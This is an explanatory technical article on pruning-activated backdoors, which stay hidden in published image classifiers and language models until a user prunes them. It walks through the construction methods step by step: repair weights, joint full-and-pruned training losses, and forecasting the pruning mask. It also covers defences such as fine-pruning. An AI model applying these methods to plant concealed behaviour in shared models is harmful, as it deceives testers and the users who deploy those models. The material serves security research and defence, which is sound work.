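# Pruning-activated backdoors in vision and language models

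## Pruning, backdoors and how shared models reach users

A pruning-activated backdoor is malicious behaviour that an attacker hides in a neural network so that it stays inactive until someone prunes the network. Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least in order to save memory or time. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and a mid-sized language model has several billion of them. Security researchers have built such backdoors into image classifiers and large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

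Suppose an attacker uploads a chat model to Hugging Face, a public hub where people share models. The model does as well as its peers on the usual benchmarks and refuses requests for dangerous help, so it passes the hub's tests. A small company downloads it and, because it is too large for the company's hardware, runs a standard pruning tool that sets half the weights to zero. The pruned copy answers the dangerous requests, even though the attacker did nothing after the upload and the pruning tool worked as intended. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that behave this way from five open language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. In the most successful case, the pruned model gave harmful answers to 95.7% of the harmful test requests.

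### What pruning deletes

Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, or removes whole units, to reduce the resources needed to run it. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero after pruning. The pruning mask is the pattern of ones and zeros that marks which weights stay. Multiplying a layer's weight matrix by the mask, entry by entry, gives the pruned layer.

Most methods build the mask by giving every weight a pruning score, meant to measure how much the model's performance would drop without it, and then deleting the weights whose scores fall below a threshold. The user picks the sparsity, often 50%, which determines the threshold. Some scores depend only on the weights, while others also depend on calibration data, a small set of inputs (such as a few hundred text samples) that the user runs through the model to see how strongly each part responds.

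Three scoring rules matter here, because the attack on language models targets all of them.

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value. It sets one threshold for each layer, so some rows of the weight matrix can lose far more weights than others. It needs no calibration data, but it is crude at high sparsity. Egashira and colleagues left 50% magnitude pruning out of their attack tests because it severely degraded even models that had not been tampered with. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, fell to 0% on several benchmarks.

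Wanda scores a weight by |W|·‖X‖₂, where ‖X‖₂ is the norm, over the calibration data, of the input feature that the weight multiplies. If a row has two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, whose input features have norms of 1 and 10, magnitude pruning would delete the 0.2. Wanda scores them 0.5 and 2.0, so it deletes the 0.5. Wanda sets a separate threshold for each row, which corresponds to one output neuron, so every neuron loses the same share of its inputs.

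SparseGPT scores each weight by W² / diag((XᵀX + λI)⁻¹), where X is the matrix of calibration inputs to the layer and λ is a constant that keeps the matrix inversion stable. If the input features are uncorrelated, XᵀX is diagonal, and with λ at zero the score reduces to W²·‖X‖₂², the square of the Wanda score, which ranks weights in the same order. The two rules differ when features are correlated. The SparseGPT score drops where other features can largely reproduce the one that a weight multiplies, because the remaining weights can compensate for the deleted one.

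SparseGPT works through the weight matrix in blocks, typically 128 columns wide. In each block it scores the weights, deletes those that score below a threshold, and adjusts the rest to keep the layer's outputs close to what they were. This adjustment complicates an attack because even the surviving weights no longer have the values the attacker gave them.

Pruning methods also differ in the shape of what they delete. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network. It can reach high sparsity with little loss of accuracy, usually without retraining, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from the scattered zeros. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as a filter in an image network (a small grid of weights that scans the image for one pattern). The resulting smaller network runs faster on any hardware, but it loses more accuracy or needs retraining. A middle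 option, 2:4 sparsity, sets two of every four consecutive weights to zero, a regular pattern that some GPUs can use to run faster. It loses more accuracy than unstructured pruning at the same 50% sparsity, and some tools reorder the matrix's columns beforehand to reduce the loss.

### Backdoors, with and without a trigger

An ordinary backdoor, which does not depend on pruning, is a planted association between an input pattern, called the trigger, and an output that the attacker wants. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, give the example of a classifier that labels a picture of a stop sign correctly, but labels it as a speed limit when a yellow square is added to the corner of the picture. A sticker on a real stop sign would cause the same error in a self-driving car that used the classifier.

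Researchers evaluate such a model with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without a trigger, that the model handles correctly. The attacker wants this to stay high to avoid suspicion. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Papers define success differently, so comparing their ASRs requires some care. For a classifier, ASR is usually the fraction of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. For the harmful-answer attack on language models, Egashira and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as a success.

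Researchers use "pruning-activated" for two different kinds of attack. In the image attacks, the backdoor works only after the classifier is pruned, and then only on pictures that contain a trigger; the pruned classifier still labels ordinary pictures correctly. In the main language-model attack, pruning alone activates the behaviour, which appears on prompts that contain no special pattern. Egashira and colleagues tested three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and inserting a chosen word into answers.

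In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, the earliest work on the subject, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) point out that their attacker must still find an application that runs the pruned classifier and get trigger images to it. The attacker of a language model has nothing more to do after uploading it. However, a user who tests the pruned classifier on ordinary images will see nothing odd, while a user of a pruned chatbot that refuses half of all harmless questions will notice the problem within minutes. A chatbot that occasionally mentions a brand would take longer to detect.

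### Producer, tester, deployer

Tian and colleagues describe the setting with three parties, and the later work fits their scheme well enough.

The producer is the attacker, who either controls all of the training or alters an existing open model before publishing it. The tester, perhaps a model hub maintainer or a security service, examines the published model with the best available backdoor detectors, unaware that anyone will compress it later. The deployer downloads the model, trusts the tester's verdict and prunes the model. The deployer then checks that accuracy has held up, but does not search for backdoors again. The attack succeeds if the model passes the tester's examination and misbehaves after the deployer prunes it.

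The tester is the least realistic of the three. Tian and colleagues conceded in 2021 that hubs did not commonly vet models in this way, but expected them to start. If nobody tests a model, an attacker does not need pruning, because an ordinary backdoor would get through. Hiding a backdoor until the model is pruned becomes more useful as testing improves. The reliance on other people's models is realistic, however. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights in training.

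The deployer decides how to prune the model, and the papers differ in how much they assume a malicious producer knows about that decision. For image classifiers, Tian and colleagues assume that deployers use a popular "auto-compress" tool, which searches for the best sparsity in each layer, and that the attacker knows both the tool and its pruning method. Egashira and colleagues assume only that the attacker knows which three methods a popular program offers. The attacker does not know which method, sparsity or calibration data a given user will choose, so the attack has to work across all of these possibilities.

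### Which tools still prune in 2026

The threat is limited by how many people prune their models. Egashira and colleagues chose their pruning methods from those available in vLLM, one of the most widely used programs for running language models. They argued in October 2025 that vLLM users could conveniently prune any model they downloaded, but that is much less true now.

The pruning code is part of LLM Compressor, a companion library from the vLLM project. vLLM's documentation for version 0.7.1 advertised SparseGPT and magnitude pruning, both in unstructured and 2:4 form, and its reference page, *llmcompressor.modifiers.pruning*, included Wanda. The library had dropped support for sparse models by early March 2026, when Sayers (2026), in *Remove sparse compression*, proposed deleting tests that had begun to fail as a result. vLLM's current guide, *Choosing the right compression algorithm*,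 warns that sparse compression, including 2:4 sparsity, is no longer supported because of a lack of hardware support and user interest. vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?*, for version 0.10.0, carries the same warning but still lists SparseGPT in its table of algorithms.

The only pruning methods left in LLM Compressor are for mixture-of-experts models, a design many recent language models use. Each layer of such a model holds a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The current version of vLLM's *llmcompressor.modifiers.pruning* lists two methods, REAP and MoNe, which both act on whole experts. REAP scores each expert by the size of its output times the weight the router gives it, averaged over the calibration text routed to that expert, and removes the experts with the lowest scores. None of the three published ways of building a pruning-activated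 backdoor targets expert pruning. However, REAP's scoring rule is public, so an attacker could compute the scores in advance, which is also how the attack on Wanda starts.

Other suppliers have moved less. Red Hat's *Supported model compression workflows*, from its 2026 documentation for a packaged version of these tools, still lists SparseGPT. NVIDIA's Model Optimizer library has modules for magnitude pruning and SparseGPT, according to *weight_sparsity*, and an NVIDIA quick-start guide shows how to bring a model written in PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks, to 2:4 sparsity. NVIDIA's recent work has focused instead on shrinking a model's architecture, and its *Changelog* (2026) records steady work on two methods for this, Minitron and Puzzletron. The company's worked example for one 30-billion-weight model follows the pruning with retraining on 100 billion tokens (word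 fragments). The language-model attack, by contrast, assumes that the user does not retrain the model after pruning.

For image models, Tian and colleagues listed PyTorch, TensorFlow, TensorRT and Core ML in 2021 as frameworks with compression tools. Magnitude pruning hardly needs a tool, since it takes only a few lines of code. Exposure has narrowed since the language-model attack was published, mostly because the default route through vLLM has closed. People are still exposed if they use older releases, NVIDIA's or Red Hat's software, or their own scripts.

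### Pruning as a cure

Researchers used pruning to remove backdoors before anyone used it to activate them. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on an earlier observation that a trigger activates neurons that are inactive on ordinary inputs. If the backdoor depends on these neurons, a defender can remove it without knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy starts to drop.

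Liu and colleagues tried this on three backdoored networks, pruning only the last convolutional layer (the last layer of filters) and stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a recogniser of spoken digits whose trigger was a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector whose trigger was a Post-it note. These drops came only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned.

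They then designed an attack to evade this defence. An attacker who expects pruning can train the network so that the backdoor and the normal task share the same small set of active neurons, and leave the rest in place as decoys. The defender then prunes only the decoys. The defence mostly failed against this "pruning-aware" attack. On the face recogniser, the attack's success rate fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. On the digit recogniser, achieving the same protection as before reduced accuracy by 55%.

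Their remedy was to prune first and then fine-tune, meaning a short round of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone tends to miss an ordinary backdoor, because clean data never excites the backdoor's neurons and training leaves silent neurons as they are. Once the attacker has moved the backdoor into busy neurons, fine-tuning reaches it. The success rates were:

| Backdoored network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
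| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, ordinary backdoor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, ordinary backdoor | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Spoken digits, pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic-sign rows look worse partly because any wrong label counted as a success there, while the other two attacks had to produce a specific label.

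Pruning later became one of the two main ways to remove backdoors from image models, along with fine-tuning. Dunnett and colleagues tested sixteen defences against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments and found that most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two seminal ones.

Results for language models are mixed. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (July 2026) released roughly 800 backdoored language models and pruned them in five ways, from removing whole attention heads (units that let the model relate one word to another) to deleting weights at random. They expected a backdoor to occupy a small, separate part of the network, so that pruning would remove it before it destroyed general ability. The results partly supported this for backdoors that make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Removing half the attention heads cut these backdoors' success rate from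 about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the other main type of layer cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights, cut the success rate to 2% at the same sparsity, but the MMLU score fell to about 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

Backdoors that turn a model's tone hostile behaved differently. At 50% sparsity, structured pruning lowered their success rate from 46% to 26%, but it also weakened the model's general ability, with MMLU falling from 0.58 to 0.44. At 90% sparsity, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. This is weak evidence that pruning can activate a backdoor, because MMLU had dropped to chance and the grader, another language model, may not judge the tone of broken text reliably. Nobody would deploy a model this damaged, and these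 backdoors were not designed to respond to pruning.

The 2018 decoy attack has part of the design that a pruning-activated backdoor needs. The attacker predicts what the defender will delete, stores the backdoor in what will survive, and fills the rest of the network with neurons that do nothing. This backdoor works both before and after pruning, so a tester with a good detector could still catch it in the published model. In attacks from 2021 onwards, the part of the network that will be pruned cancels the malicious behaviour, so the backdoor becomes active only after pruning.

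## How deleting small weights can switch a behaviour on

A pruning-activated backdoor has to meet four conditions at once. Tian and colleagues wrote them as a single formula for image classifiers. Call the unpruned model f and the pruned model f̂. Take any ordinary picture x with correct label y, add the trigger to get a second picture x_tr, and let t be the label the attacker wants. The formula requires

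f(x) = y and f̂(x) = y and f(x_tr) = y and f̂(x_tr) = t.

| | Ordinary input | Triggered input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned model | correct label | correct label |
| Pruned model | correct label | attacker's label |

The model behaves harmfully only in the bottom right cell, where it has been pruned and the picture contains the trigger, and neither the tester nor the deployer checks that case. Even a tester who guessed the trigger would see nothing wrong, because the unpruned model labels triggered pictures correctly.

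*Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2025) states the same conditions with the pruning mask written out. The pruned model is f(x; M⊙W), where W is the weights, M is the mask and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The conditions are hard to meet together because the pruned model is the unpruned one with some weights set to zero, so the attacker cannot train the two separately. Any difference between their answers to a triggered picture has to come from the deleted weights.

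The language-model attack has no trigger pattern, so the conditions have to be read more loosely. When the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests, those requests replace the triggered inputs. Ordinary questions replace them for the other two behaviours. Because there is also no single correct answer to compare with, Egashira and colleagues instead require that the unpruned model score about as well as the original on benchmarks and misbehave about as rarely, and that the attack success rate rise after pruning.

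### A unit with four weights

All four conditions can hold in a single artificial neuron. Suppose its weights are (1.0, 0.6, −0.5, −0.4). It multiplies each input by the matching weight, adds the results and fires if the sum is positive. The neuron should fire on a clean input but not on a triggered one. The attacker wants it to fire on the triggered input after pruning.

Magnitude pruning at 50% deletes the two weights with the smallest absolute values, −0.5 and −0.4. The outputs are:

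| Input | Before pruning | After magnitude pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1.0, fires | 1.0, fires |
| Triggered: (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.3, silent | 0.6, fires |

Here 0.6 is the injected weight, and −0.5 and −0.4 are the repair weights. Pruning removes the repair weights first because each is smaller in magnitude than 0.6. Together they add up to −0.9, which more than cancels the injected weight. Pruning scores weights one at a time, but the unit's output depends on their sum, so several small weights can together cancel a larger one.

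The same arithmetic works for any number of weights. Write k for the weights that survive pruning and r for the repair weights that pruning deletes. The output is k·x + r·x before pruning and k·x afterwards. On triggered inputs, the attacker needs k·x to be positive and r·x to be negative and larger in magnitude. On clean inputs, r·x must be too small to change the answer. The attacker cannot make the repair weights large, because they would then survive pruning. In the example, the −0.5 weight alone would leave a triggered output of 0.1, so the backdoor would already be active in the published model. To cancel more, the attacker has to use more small weights. Real layers have room for this because each unit typically has hundreds or thousands of inputs.

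Ordinary models also seem to have unnecessary small weights. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, pruned BERT, an early language model from Google, by magnitude and then trained it further. Removing 30–40% of the weights did not affect how well the model later learned new tasks. An attacker can therefore change many of the smallest weights with little loss of clean accuracy. Deleting these weights from an ordinary model does little harm because their effects are minor or redundant, whereas the attacker has trained them to push in the same direction whenever the trigger appears.

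In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) trained a full-sized image classifier, ResNet18, with a pruning-activated backdoor and tracked the margin of a single input as they pruned the network. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so a negative margin means that the classifier gives the wrong label. The margin was 2.55 both before pruning and at 12% sparsity, then fell to 1.23 at 16% and −2.83 at 17%. One would expect a drop this steep if pruning had begun to remove the weights that were suppressing the backdoor, although this result comes from one input to one network.

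### When the user picks another method

The four-weight attack depends on predicting which weights the user will delete. Suppose the user prunes with Wanda, and the four input features have norms of 1, 1, 1 and 2 on the calibration data. The fourth weight is the smallest, but it multiplies the feature with the largest norm, so its score is twice its magnitude.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Fourth weight |
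| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Feature norm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Magnitude score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wanda score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| SparseGPT score, XᵀX diagonal | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Wanda deletes the second and third weights, which removes the injected weight but leaves one repair weight. The triggered output is therefore −0.4, so the unit stays inactive and the attack fails.

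The SparseGPT row is calculated with a diagonal XᵀX, whose entries are 1, 1, 1 and 4, and with λ set to zero. Each score is then the square of the Wanda score, so SparseGPT would choose the same two weights as Wanda. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive this reduction in general in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, which introduced Wanda.

Feature norms can differ by much more than a factor of two. Sun and colleagues designed Wanda around an earlier finding that, in language models with roughly 6 billion weights or more, a few features are about 100 times larger than typical ones. A tiny weight attached to such a feature can have one of the highest Wanda scores in its row, so an attacker who uses magnitude alone to predict which weights Wanda will delete will sometimes be badly wrong.

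The attacker can avoid this problem by using weights that score low under every rule. With weights (1.0, −0.3, −0.3, 0.4) and the same feature norms, the triggered output is −0.2 before pruning. Magnitude pruning and Wanda, whose scores are 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, both delete the two weights of −0.3, which raises the triggered output to 0.4. Egashira and colleagues compute only Wanda scores and use them to target all three methods, because the scores correlate strongly across methods.

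### What can spoil the forecast

Even an attacker who knows the scoring rule can mispredict which weights will be pruned, because the prediction uses scores from the original model, while the user prunes the attacked one. Training changes the weights in between. Repair weights that start near zero have to grow before they can cancel the backdoor behaviour, and this growth makes pruning less likely to remove them.

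The activations also change during pruning. Wanda prunes a network layer by layer and computes each layer's scores from activations that have passed through the pruned earlier layers. Once pruning has removed the repair weights from the first few layers, the later layers receive different inputs from those the attacker measured. The user's calibration data may also differ from the attacker's.

SparseGPT's adjustment of the surviving weights can also defeat an attack, even when the attacker correctly predicts which weights will be deleted. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, derive a formula in which the size of the adjustment depends on how strongly the input features are correlated. In the earlier example, with weights (1.0, 0.6, −0.5, −0.4), suppose that every feature has a norm of 1 and that the last three tend to occur together, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair. SparseGPT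 deletes −0.5 and −0.4, as the attacker predicted, but compensates by lowering the 0.6 by 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.72, to −0.12, so the unit stays inactive on the triggered input. With a correlation of 0.2, the injected weight would fall only to 0.42 and the attack would work. (SparseGPT moves through the columns in order and corrects only those it has not yet reached, so the example assumes that the two repair columns come first.)

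These corrections also make the mask harder for an attacker to predict. SparseGPT scores each block of columns using weights that already include the corrections from earlier blocks. Frantar and Alistarh chose this design because corrections can change weights substantially, and a mask that accounts for them gives better results. For 2:4 sparsity, the blocks are only four columns wide, so SparseGPT makes nearly all its choices about which weights to delete after many corrections that the attacker did not see.

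SparseGPT's corrections depend on the calibration data, so the user's choice of data matters more for SparseGPT than for Wanda. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compares calibration sets on Llama-3.1-8B at 60% sparsity. Average benchmark scores varied across the sets by 18.8 points with SparseGPT and 4.4 points with Wanda. On Qwen2.5-7B, switching between two of the sets changed the score by 23.9 points with SparseGPT and 13.9 with Wanda. These results are only indirect evidence about backdoors, because they measure general ability in models without backdoors, at a higher sparsity than the attack experiments used.

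Egashira and colleagues tested how the attack fares when the attacker and the user have different calibration data. Their attacker computed scores on C4, a large collection of web text, while the user normally calibrated on WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia. They then changed the user's calibration data to Open Platypus, a set of reasoning problems. For the refusal attack on Qwen2.5-7B at 50% sparsity, this change lowered the success rate from 67.8% to 28.3% with SparseGPT, but only from 98.4% to 97.3% with Wanda.

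### Why it mostly holds

Further training usually leaves the ranking of a model's weights by size almost intact. Gordon and colleagues compared the weights that magnitude pruning would remove from BERT before and after they fine-tuned it on a new task. The two sets differed by less than 6%. On average, a weight's position moved by 0% to 4% of the full ranking, depending on the task and learning rate. Training for longer made little difference, because the order soon settled again. *Movement Pruning* (2020) reports the same stability and treats it as a weakness of magnitude pruning, because one can predict with high confidence before fine-tuning which weights it will remove.

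Neither experiment involved an attacker. Gordon and colleagues also found that small weights changed rank by magnitude more than large ones did. Repair weights are among the smallest, and the attacker trains them deliberately. The stable ranking in ordinary fine-tuning makes it plausible that an attacker can forecast well which weights will be pruned, but it does not show how accurate the forecast is for an attacked model.

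Egashira and colleagues measured how the attacker's training and a change of calibration data together affect the weights' pruning scores. They compared each weight's score in the original model, calibrated on C4, with its score in the attacked model, calibrated on WikiText. In Qwen2.5-7B with the word-insertion attack, the two sets of Wanda scores correlated strongly. The repair weights were the exception because their scores rose noticeably, but most still ranked low enough for pruning to delete them. The correlation was weaker for SparseGPT.

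They also counted how many repair weights each method deleted. The table gives the percentage for five models, averaged over the three malicious behaviours:

| Model | Magnitude 20% | SparseGPT 20% | SparseGPT 50% | SparseGPT 2:4 | Wanda 20% | Wanda 50% | Wanda 2:4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 92.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
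| Mistral-7B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 92.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 95.5 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.3 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 93.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

Pruning removes more than 99% of the repair weights in 23 of the 35 combinations, and at least 91.8% in the rest. Random deletion at 50% sparsity would remove only half of them.

The exceptions fall into three groups. SparseGPT with 2:4 sparsity failed to remove 6–8% of the repair weights in every model. In OLMo-2, pruning removed less than 99% of them in every setting except SparseGPT at 50%, for no obvious reason. In Qwen2.5, the share removed was slightly under 99% with magnitude pruning and SparseGPT at 20%.

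SparseGPT's repeated corrections are a likelier cause of its result than the 2:4 pattern. The pattern does force one repair weight to survive when three fall in the same group of four, but Wanda faces the same restriction and deleted about 98% or more of the repair weights. The word-insertion attack also used a much smaller set of repair weights than the other two attacks, which should have made such groups rarer, yet SparseGPT deleted almost the same share in all three.

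Deleting the repair weights does not guarantee that the attack works. SparseGPT at 50% removed 99.8% of them from the Llama model built to give harmful answers, but the pruned model gave such answers to only 36% of the test requests. One possible reason, shown in the four-weight example, is that SparseGPT can weaken the injected weights even when it removes every repair weight.

### The safety margin

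The forecast can be this accurate because the attacker only needs to predict part of the mask. Weights near the user's threshold would be hard to predict, since a small change in score could move them across it. Egashira and colleagues avoid those weights by placing the repair in the lowest-scoring 1–5%, while they expect users to prune 20–50%.

For a repair weight at the top of the lowest 5% to survive pruning at 20% sparsity, its score has to overtake those of another 15% of the weights it competes with. At 50% sparsity, it has to overtake 45%. For comparison, Gordon and colleagues saw an average shift of at most about 4% in BERT. The measurements are consistent with survival being harder at higher sparsity. Wanda deleted a larger share of the repair weights at 50% sparsity than at 20% in all five models, and so did SparseGPT in every model except Gemma-2, where both figures were 99.9%.

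With such a margin, the attacker also does not need to know the user's exact sparsity. Any setting well above 5% will remove nearly all of the repair weights, as long as the ranking is reasonably stable.

However, shrinking the repair set does not keep improving the forecast of which weights pruning will delete. The word-insertion attack used only the lowest-scoring 1% of weights for repair, while the other two attacks used the lowest 5%. Pruning at 20% sparsity still usually deleted a slightly smaller share of the repair weights in the word-insertion attack. With Wanda on Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, it deleted 99.2% of them, compared with 99.6% and 99.7% in the other two attacks. The size of the set may not be the reason, because the behaviours also differ. But fewer weights probably have to change more to cancel the same behaviour, and larger changes raise their scores, which makes them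 less likely to be pruned.

The other two methods for building a pruning-activated backdoor handle the forecast differently. Tian and colleagues have to predict how heavily an automatic tool will prune each layer, and update the prediction as they retrain the model. Guo and colleagues restrict the weights during training so that the user's 2:4 mask has to match the one they planned for.

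## Training the full and the pruned image classifier together

Tian and colleagues posted their paper in April 2021 and described it as the first to use compression to hide a backdoor in a model. They dropped that description from the 2022 journal version, where they acknowledge two groups that had concurrently hidden backdoors behind quantization. Neither group had tried pruning, so the pruning attack first appeared in this paper. The main pruning results are the same in both versions. For the journal version, they revised the quantization figures, tested the pruning attack against a less convenient pruning method and added a section on limitations.

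In this design, the attacker trains the full network together with a pruned copy that shares its weights. The attacker makes a new pruned copy from the current weights at every training step. The attacker controls all of training but never chooses which weights will hold the backdoor and which will cancel it.

### A loss with four terms

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. In the notation of the four conditions, where f is the full classifier and f̂ the pruned copy, each classifier has its own loss:

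L_full = (1 − β)·ℓ(f(x), y) + β·ℓ(f(x_tr), y)

L_pruned = (1 − γ)·ℓ(f̂(x), y) + γ·ℓ(f̂(x_tr), t)

The attacker minimises L_full + α·L_pruned, summed over the training pictures. The constants α, β and γ weight the terms. The function ℓ is a standard measure of error such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the desired label.

Each of the four terms corresponds to one condition the attack must meet. ℓ(f(x), y) is the ordinary training loss. ℓ(f(x_tr), y) penalises the full classifier for misclassifying images that contain the trigger, which keeps the backdoor inactive while the tester examines the model. For the pruned copy, ℓ(f̂(x), y) preserves the accuracy that the deployer will check, and ℓ(f̂(x_tr), t) installs the backdoor.

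Suppose a picture shows a frog with a white square in the corner, and the target label is "ship". Early in training, the full classifier gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, so its error is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. The pruned copy gives "ship" a probability of only 0.05, so its error is about 3.0. If the two errors have similar weight in the training loss, the next updates will mostly make the pruned copy more likely to classify the picture as "ship".

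The same weights can work for both classifiers because the deleted ones have no effect on the pruned copy. At an earlier stage, the four-weight unit from the previous section has weights (1.0, 0.6, −0.1, −0.1), and pruning it by magnitude to 50% sets the last two to zero. On the triggered input (0, 1, 1, 1), the full unit gives 0.4, so it fires when it should stay silent. The full classifier's loss therefore pushes the last three weights down. The pruned copy's loss pushes the 0.6 up but doesn't affect the two small weights. The two losses push the 0.6 in opposite directions but push the small weights only down, so the small weights become the repair weights.

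Making a new pruned copy at every step also keeps the repair weights small. If a repair weight grew larger in magnitude than 0.6, pruning would keep it and remove the weight of 0.6 instead. The pruned copy would then stop responding to the trigger, and its loss would rise.

Both terms of the loss are necessary. L_pruned creates the backdoor, and L_full penalises it if it already works in the unpruned model. When Tian and colleagues trained classifiers without L_full, a backdoor detector identified them far more easily. Evans and Tanner later used a similar joint loss on a language model.

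The paper's standard version of the attack uses the loss above. A second, "distilled" version compares the full classifier with an ordinary clean classifier instead of with the correct labels. If the clean classifier rates a picture as 90% frog and 6% cat, the full classifier is trained to give similar numbers, including for the wrong answers. The attacker also trains on pictures altered to make these two classifiers disagree as much as possible. The distilled version is meant to make the published model resemble a clean one in more than its final answers, and it made the model harder to detect in most pruning settings.

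### Forecasting the rate for each layer

To make the pruned copy, the attacker has to know how the user will prune. The user gives the auto-compress tool a set of validation images and an overall pruning rate (0.3 means 30% sparsity), and the tool picks a rate for each layer. It might remove 10% of one layer and 50% of another.

An attacker who knows the overall pruning rate can still mispredict how many filters the tool will remove from each layer. For example, if two layers have ten equally large filters each, an overall rate of 0.3 removes six filters. The attacker might train the classifier expecting the tool to remove two from the first layer and four from the second. If the tool instead removes four from the first and two from the second, the second layer keeps two filters that suppress the backdoor, and the first loses two that the pruned classifier was meant to keep.

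The attacker needs the layer rates during training, but they depend on the trained model. Running the tool at every training step would take too long, because each run takes tens of seconds and training has many thousands of steps. Tian and colleagues therefore have the attacker first train a clean classifier as a stand-in, prune it with the tool and record the rate for each layer. The attacker then trains the backdoored classifier with those rates fixed and runs the tool on the result. If the tool now gives noticeably different rates, the attacker trains again with the new ones, and repeats this until the rates used in training match the tool's output.

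Tian and colleagues acknowledge that repeated forecasting may never settle, but it was rarely necessary. For a known rate, they used it in only one of twelve combinations of dataset, network and attack version, the standard attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It raised the attack success rate there from 73.1% to 98.2% and lowered clean accuracy after pruning from 90.4% to 89.9%.

### Results at a known rate

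The experiments used two collections of colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures of everyday objects and animals in ten classes, and GTSRB has more than 50,000 pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes. On each collection, Tian and colleagues attacked three common network designs: VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet, which is meant for phones. The trigger was a white square. For every combination, they trained five classifiers, each with a different target class.

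To simulate the user, they pruned the model with an auto-compress tool from Microsoft's NNI project. The tool applied magnitude pruning to whole filters, removing those with the lowest ℓ1 norms (the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights). It set the pruning rate for each layer using 1,000 training images, none of which the attacker had used for the forecast.

The table gives percentages averaged over the five target classes, at an overall rate of 0.3. The accuracy figures for attacked classifiers come from the distilled version.

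| Dataset and network | Clean classifier, accuracy | Attacked, before pruning | Attacked, after pruning | ASR after pruning, distilled | ASR after pruning, standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 91.6 | 96.8 | 98.2 (73.1 with one forecast) |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 92.6 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 80.5 |
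| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 82.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 96.7 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 97.6 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.3 |

Before pruning, the distilled classifiers are within half a point of the accuracy of clean ones. Their accuracy is at most 1.1 points lower on triggered pictures than on ordinary ones, so even a tester who guessed the white square would learn very little from trying it. The standard version is easier to notice, because its unpruned classifiers were 1.6 to 2.7 points less accurate than clean ones on CIFAR-10.

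Pruning lowers the distilled classifiers' clean accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points, except for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which loses 3.9. Tian and colleagues consider even that loss normal for compression, but they do not report the accuracy of a clean VGG-16 pruned to the same rate, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the backdoor. Someone deploying a downloaded model would have the same problem, because they would have no clean version to compare it with.

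The distilled attack's success rate had a standard deviation across the five target classes of more than 8 points for VGG-16 and MobileNet on CIFAR-10, but 0.3 points or less for ResNet-18 and MobileNet on GTSRB. This variation matters less to an attacker than to a researcher, because the attacker can train several classifiers, prune each one privately and publish whichever works best.

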